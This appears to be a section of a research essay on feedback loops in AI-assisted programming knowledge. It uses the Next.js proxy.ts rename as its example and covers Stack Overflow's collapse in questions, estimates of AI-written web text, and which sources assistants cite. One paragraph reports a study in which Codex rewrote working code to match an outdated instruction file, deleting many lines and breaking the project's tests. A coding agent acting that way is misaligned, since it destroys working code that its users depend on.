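A programming question with one right answer can fall into either group, and a recent change makes the wrong one more likely. If assistants first answer the logging request with middleware.ts, the loop will fill the results with that answer. The assistants will then agree, so a developer who checks a second one will get the same answer.

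### What an official page changes

None of these simulations guaranteed that an authoritative page would stay in the model's input. Next.js has one in its reference documentation.

Suppose an assistant reads ten pages about logging in Next.js 16, nine naming middleware.ts and one naming proxy.ts. Someone then publishes an article that copies the file name from one of the ten at random, and the article replaces a randomly chosen page. If this repeats until all ten pages name the same file, the chance that the file is proxy.ts is 10%, its starting share.

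Now suppose the correct page is the official reference and always stays among the ten, so articles can only replace the other nine. Let $m$ be the chance that the assistant ignores the pages and writes middleware.ts from memory, and $s$ the long-run average share of the nine pages that name proxy.ts. The share settles when a new article is as likely to name proxy.ts as the page it replaces:

$$s = (1-m)\,\frac{1+9s}{10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{1-m}{1+9m}$$

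| Situation | Long-run result |
| --- | --- |
| No permanent page | All pages agree, with a 10% chance that they name proxy.ts |
| Version 16 reference always present, $m=0$ | Every page names proxy.ts |
| Version 16 reference always present, $m=0.1$ | 47% of the other pages name proxy.ts |
| Version 15 and 16 references always present, $m=0$ | 50% of the other pages name proxy.ts |

In the second row, the loop that caused the trouble spreads the correct answer, though this takes about 140 articles on average. If the assistant cites its own articles more often than the reference, the correct answer still spreads, but more slowly. In the third row, relying on memory for one answer in ten undoes about half of the benefit. The last row applies if the search ignores versions, because the version 15 page is also official and is correct for that version.

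Real assistants don't copy pages at random, so the percentages are only illustrative. But they suggest that the documentation for the right version has to be in the input every time, and that the model has to follow it. Vercel's tests show how hard it can be to get a model to do that.

Running the code is the other check that the simulations lacked. It would reveal the error in an article containing the hybrid file, but an article about middleware.ts could stay in circulation until Vercel removes support for that file. Someone also has to run the code before publishing, and a site that turns assistant answers into articles has little reason to.

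### Coding agents that read model-written text

None of these simulations was designed to test programming questions. The closest evidence comes from coding agents that use notes or code written by models, and most of it covers only one round of the loop.

Notes that models write for agents have had mixed results. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, agents worked with project instructions that a model generated from the code. Their success rate fell by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on another, neither a significant change, while costs rose by at least 20%. Agents did significantly better with instructions that the projects' developers wrote. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a similar result from SkillsBench, where agents scored 1.3 points lower with skills that models wrote for themselves than with no skills. By contrast, model-written skills often beat handcrafted ones in *Managing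 Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), though the gains were small for software engineering, probably because the models were already good at it.

Outdated notes can do more harm. In a case from *Codified Context* (2026), a design document for a game still described data fields that the developers had replaced, and an agent used it to route damage calculations through a deprecated part of the code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, OpenAI's Codex rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines. The projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

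Without those tests, the rewrite could create a small retrieval loop inside the project. The next agent would find code that matched the outdated file and see no sign of a problem.

Only one of these studies follows a model through several rounds of its own output. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 tasks in which each request built on the code from earlier turns. All six broke things that had worked before, mostly because new code conflicted with earlier code. The study also tested recaps of the conversation and a verification gate, which checks the code before the conversation continues. Only the gate consistently helped both the stronger and the weaker models.

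## Field data: question sites, AI-written pages and what assistants cite

In experiments, the training and retrieval loops do the most damage when people add nothing new and models draw mainly on text written by other models. People now add almost nothing new to Stack Overflow. How much models draw on AI-written text varies greatly with the kind of question people ask.

### Stack Overflow's question count

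Stack Overflow received about 207,000 new questions in March 2014, its busiest month. In September 2026 it received 969, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. That is a fall of 99.5%.

The recent monthly figures are a little unstable. Anyone can query a public copy of the site's database, and three outlets published different totals for December 2025. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gave 3,862, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gave 3,314, and KIberblick gave 4,166. The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete older ones, so the real fall is probably steeper than the data show.

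The yearly totals in PPC Land's article make the phases easier to tell apart. The last column is the average yearly change since the row above.

| Year | New questions | Change per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | −7% |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | −1% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −15% |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

People usually date Stack Overflow's decline to 2014, when it set its monthly record, but the yearly total peaked in 2016. Either way, the decline began well before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) attributes it to a change in moderation around 2014, after which moderators closed more questions and closed them faster. PPC Land mentions a study of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received unexplained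 downvotes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* describes some developers leaving for friendlier programming groups on Discord and Telegram from about 2020.

These older causes can't explain what followed. If the site had kept shrinking by 15% a year after November 2022, when it received 109,120 questions, it would still have received about 58,000 in September 2026, sixty times the actual number. The 15% rate is a pessimistic assumption, since the pandemic had inflated the 2020 total. Meanwhile, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), which draws on its yearly survey.

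### Separating ChatGPT from the older decline

An extrapolation shows that something changed but not what caused it. To investigate the cause, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Users of the Russian-language Stack Overflow and of Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two sites were mathematics forums, and the free version of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics at the time.

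The team fitted the following equation to weekly counts of questions and answers from January 2022 to May 2023:

$$\log(\text{Posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta \,\text{Treated}_{p,t} + \varepsilon_{p,t}$$

Here $p$ is the site and $t$ is the week. The term $\alpha_p$ captures each site's usual size, and $\lambda_t$ captures whatever affected all the sites in a given week, such as a holiday. "Treated" equals 1 for Stack Overflow from the week of ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. So $\beta$ measures how much more Stack Overflow changed than the comparison sites did. This design is called difference-in-differences.

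The estimate was $\beta = -0.163$, or 15% fewer posts on average over the six months. The gap widened as people took up ChatGPT and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. In raw numbers, weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000. At the earlier rate of decline, about 7,000 a year, a drop that size would have taken roughly three years.

The 25% figure covers only the first half-year and is weak evidence about the present. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend the comparison because models soon became available in Russia and China and improved at mathematics, which made all four comparison sites unsuitable.

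Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that this design also attributes to ChatGPT anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow. They compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for facts or procedures, such as r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities. When they repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found "effects" as large as those in the published studies, because posting trends in different kinds of community were already diverging. At the real launch date, posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

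This is a fair warning against taking 15% or 25% as exact. However, the Stack Overflow estimate held up when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues allowed each site its own trend, and no drift before 2022 resembles the later yearly falls of 41%, 49% and 73%. The Reddit result covers mostly non-programming subjects, and its main comparison ends in May 2023, but it does show that people in general didn't stop asking strangers for help. Programmers asked far fewer questions on one site that was strict about them, at a time when a tool trained partly on that site's answers began to offer immediate replies without the same strictness.

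### Which questions disappeared

Python and JavaScript had some of the largest falls in posts. Across 69 language tags, languages used in more public GitHub projects tended to have larger falls (a correlation of −0.45). Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running computations on graphics cards, rose slightly, but not significantly. This pattern makes sense if assistants are better at languages with plenty of training data and people switch to them for those languages.

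A later study, *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern over more years, using over two million Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025. Across 30 languages, the mix of questions shifted most in the most common ones. Subjects with little earlier material gained share. For example, questions tagged "openai-api" grew from 0.008% to 0.150% of the total.

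Han and colleagues also had a model rate the difficulty of 54,600 sampled questions. The share rated basic fell from about a third before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while the advanced share rose from 15% to 53.8%. They conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first while harder knowledge persists, but these are shares of a shrinking total. If the same shares held across the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month in November 2022 to about 2,000 in December 2025. That would be a drop of almost 90%, though basic questions fell faster.

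*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) counts 6,503 tags that first appeared on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release. Among older tags, the ten fastest-growing included next.js13, spring-boot-3 and php-8.2. All three versions came out within weeks of ChatGPT, so their tags started from almost nothing and were bound to grow quickly. Still, developers clearly did ask about new versions on the site in 2023.

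When Next.js 13 came out, Stack Overflow was receiving about 109,000 questions a month. Next.js 16, which renamed middleware.ts to proxy.ts, came out in October 2025. The month before, the site received about 6,000 questions across all subjects, so there can't be many pages where other users explain the new name.

### Fewer people to answer

In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts fell by about 8% among first-time posters, 22% among users with 1 to 100 earlier posts, and 15% among those with more. Experienced users and experts cut back on answers more than on questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering earns less recognition when fewer people visit.

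Later evidence on the most expert users is less reassuring. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputation scores withdrew at an accelerating rate.

AI may not have started the decline on Ethereum Stack Exchange either. On this site for Ethereum blockchain developers, users with 10,000 or more reputation points wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 but only 10.9% in 2022. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) therefore doesn't attribute the loss of experts to assistants. It considers them a possible cause of the later drop in questions, from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and of the rise in the median wait for a first answer from 3.35 to 12.83 hours.

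According to the same study, questions posted on the site since 2022 are usually ones that an assistant failed to settle. Each new page may therefore be worth more to a lab than an old one, because it records something that models get wrong, but there are very few new pages.

### Rules on AI answers, and the sale of the archive

Stack Overflow is an unlikely source of contamination, because it banned answers written by ChatGPT within a week of ChatGPT's release. The post announcing the ban got more votes than any other on the network's discussion site. In 2023 the company overturned the ban, and moderators went on strike from June to August. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) shows that 125 moderators signed the strike letter and that fewer questions were closed during those months. The strike ended when the company agreed to let moderators remove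 AI-generated posts, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024).

Enforcement is imperfect and depends on volunteers recognising AI text. Still, because of the rule, the site's recent questions and answers probably contain less AI text than most of the web.

The company also sells access to what its users wrote. It made data agreements with Google and, in May 2024, with OpenAI, which was to train on the content and bring it into ChatGPT with attribution. Contributors disliked both deals. The OpenAI announcement received 1,065 more votes against it than for it. Some users deleted their old answers or replaced them with gibberish in protest, and moderators restored many of the originals. Scholtz and colleagues read 81 posts by established users and found almost unanimous complaints about credit and payment. Those users chose to reply to the announcements, so the sample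 represents the most committed contributors, whose loss would hurt the site most, better than it represents everyone who ever posted.

Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. In a reply reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company argues that its content reaches developers through AI tools, and that developers now come to the site with harder questions or to verify AI answers. The reply also cites a survey in which 64% of respondents said they visit less often for simple questions. The company has also started a trial of Stack Overflow for Agents, where coding agents share solutions and verify them. This could be a valuable external check if the agents run each solution before endorsing it, but it would be a retrieval loop if they only read and agree.

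### An ageing archive

About 24 million questions and 36 million answers remain online, and less than half a percent of the questions are from 2025. As PPC Land remarks, the archive therefore increasingly describes an older generation of tools.

Copying within the site seems to be a minor problem. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of posts are duplicates. Outdated answers probably matter more, because nothing removes an answer that was right when it was posted. Later visitors used to add corrections in comments, and KIberblick gives the example of a comment that a solution no longer works from version 3 on. An assistant that retrieves the page can use such a comment if the passage it copies includes it. With fewer visitors, fewer people write these comments, so an answer that recommends middleware.ts may now stay uncorrected even if many developers privately discover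 that the file is deprecated.

Question counts don't measure how many of the 36 million answers no longer work. The share of outdated answers must grow as long as libraries keep changing and people don't edit or replace old answers.

### How much new writing comes from models

The best-known estimate of AI-written text on the web comes from Graphite, a marketing agency. Its researchers ran three AI detectors on more than 55,000 randomly selected web articles of at least 100 words, published between January 2020 and March 2026. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* reports that the AI-written share of new articles reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. Since about January 2025 it has stayed around 50%.

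A steady half is much milder than the total replacement in the harshest simulations. It also happens to be the human share below which learning slows in Amin and colleagues' model. But Graphite counted web articles of every kind. Documentation, code and forum answers may have quite different shares, and labs filter web text before training on it.

Detectors also make mistakes, and the effect depends on how common AI text is. Graphite measured the error rates of one detector, made by Surfer, and found that it flagged 4.2% of human articles as AI-written and missed 0.6% of AI-written ones. If a detector flags a share $q$ of a sample, the true share $p$ is then

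$$p = \frac{q - 0.042}{1 - 0.042 - 0.006}$$

Correcting for the detector's error rates lowers a measured 50% to 48%, which hardly matters, but it lowers a measured 14% to about 10%, so more than a quarter of the apparent AI text would be false alarms. The correction assumes that the same error rates apply to these articles, which is doubtful for text that a person and a model wrote together. The 2026 estimate also used other detectors.

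Ibrahim and Zaki's Reddit measurements are the nearest thing here to an independent check. They scored 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments from before ChatGPT and from 2024–25. Between the two periods, the AI-written share of posts rose only 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby communities, and comments showed no extra rise. Comparing the two groups cancels out a detector's constant errors, but it would also miss any increase that was equal in both, so the result can't be compared directly with Graphite's 50%. It suggests that AI text is not spreading much faster in communities where people ask for advice than elsewhere on Reddit.

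### What search engines and assistants show

The retrieval loop depends on which pages assistants read. Graphite's 2025 study, *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in ten categories, and the sources that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited for a smaller set of questions based on those terms. People wrote 86% of the articles in Google's results and 82% of those that the two assistants cited.

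Graphite concludes that AI-written articles do badly in search. They make up half of all new articles but only 14% of results, though this comparison overstates how badly they do because Google also ranks articles from before ChatGPT. In a fairer test, Graphite picked one human and one AI article from the results of the same search, and the human one tended to rank higher. AI-written articles also held only 7% of first places. Human articles may rank higher because they are better, or because they are older and have more links pointing to them.

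In their paper on retrieval loops, Druck and Smith classified 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as AI-written, and 42.7% in June. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 18%, because Druck and Smith used another detector, GPTZero, and counted pages it labelled "mixed" as AI-written. Most of their questions also asked for the best product or place of some kind, a subject companies have a commercial reason to write about in bulk.

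The split by question type is more informative:

| Questions | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing named things, such as restaurants | 41.1% | 45.8% |
| Open-ended, such as how to improve one's personal branding | 20.6% | 27.5% |

The rise between January and June is harder to dismiss than the overall level, because Druck and Smith used the same method both times and the increases exceed the margins of error. But two dates are too few to tell a trend from a change in how ChatGPT picks its sources.

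None of these questions was about programming. Graphite's study included only articles and lists, so it would have skipped reference pages and forum threads. In its Google results, articles that were almost certainly AI-written made up 10.8% of the technology category, compared with 4.5% for food and 14.1% for productivity.

*Navigating the Shift*, a 2026 University of Toronto paper by Chen, Wang and colleagues, classified the sources that Google and AI assistants gave for 300 questions about consumer electronics. Community sites such as Reddit made up 34% of Google's results, but 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Both assistants leaned towards independent media and review sites. If they treated software questions the same way, they would seldom cite a Stack Overflow page even when it had the best answer.

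The assistants also cited newer pages. For electronics, the median page was 62 days old for Claude and 80 for GPT-4o, compared with 130 for Google, counting only pages whose date the researchers could find. Citing recent pages should help with renamed files, but it would also favour AI-written pages, since these are all recent.

Finally, citations don't show everything that went into an answer. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o search results and asked it to rank well-known products, 16% of the names it ranked appeared in none of the results and so came from the model's memory.

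### Who pays for the next page

Assistants can look things up only if people keep writing pages, and many people write them because visits bring advertising or customers. *AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI platform that answers questions itself and so keeps users who would otherwise have visited the source. In the model, the platform gains immediately, while the later loss of new writing mostly harms others, so it sends too few visitors to sources. Information that is expensive to produce can then become "subcritical", meaning that existing content no longer brings in enough to replace itself.

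In a simple model, a site grows if each article earns enough from its visitors to pay for more than one new article. Suppose each article pays for 1.5. In a randomised experiment with 1,065 people that PPC Land describes, Google's AI summaries cut clicks to other websites by 39.8% when they appeared. That loss would reduce the 1.5 to 0.9, and the site would shrink by a tenth each round. A site whose articles each paid for two new ones would still grow, but more slowly. The 1.5 is invented, and the real figure surely differs from site to site.

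In Chan's model, this can happen even if every answer is accurate and every user behaves sensibly, so it is a separate concern from contamination. It gets worse because search engines use visits as a sign of which pages people find useful, so fewer visits lead to poorer rankings, which push more people towards AI answers. Chan's remedies include royalties to make up for the lost visitors, audits of where information came from, and special payments for topics that much else depends on.

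The model is theoretical and fits technical writing unevenly. It applies well to independent tutorials funded by advertising. But Vercel pays for the Next.js documentation by selling hosting, and would want developers and their agents to read it even if nobody saw an advertisement. Stack Overflow's contributors were rewarded with recognition rather than money, and an assistant diverts recognition just as effectively. Data licences differ from Chan's royalties because they pay the company that runs the site, not the people who write the answers.

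### Where new technical knowledge goes

New knowledge about software still reaches the public web, mostly through channels where no volunteer has to ask a question. Software makers publish documentation and release notes. Developers publish code that uses the new features and report faults in each project's issue tracker, a public list of bugs and requests. KIberblick recommends asking in GitHub Discussions or a project's own forum, where the answer remains visible. Makers also write more for machines to read. Google, for example, has opened a service that lets software search about 40 million documentation pages, which it re-indexes every 24 hours.

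For a change like the file rename, these sources are probably enough. Some agents passed the Next.js tests without being given the documentation. If any of them relied on memory, they must have learned the new name almost entirely from documentation, code and other pages, because Stack Overflow was getting almost no new questions by the time the file was renamed.

Documentation is a weaker substitute for the rest of what question sites recorded. Reference pages are organized by feature, while people asking questions describe a symptom without yet knowing which feature is causing it. Issue trackers also contain symptoms, but each covers one project, and many problems come from the interaction of two. Someone interviewed by Techzine argued for a public forum on the grounds that models can only speculate about problems nobody has solved yet, so people have to investigate them.

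Developers may well still be working out answers to technical problems, but in places the public can't read. A developer who corrects an assistant three times before the code works has produced much the same information as an old Stack Overflow thread, including the failed attempts. That information stays in a private conversation that only the assistant's maker can use, and only if its terms allow it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues saw a risk to competition in this, since the company with the most users could keep learning while its rivals lost the public data they relied on. Search engines and other labs also can't read answers that move into company wikis or closed chat groups.
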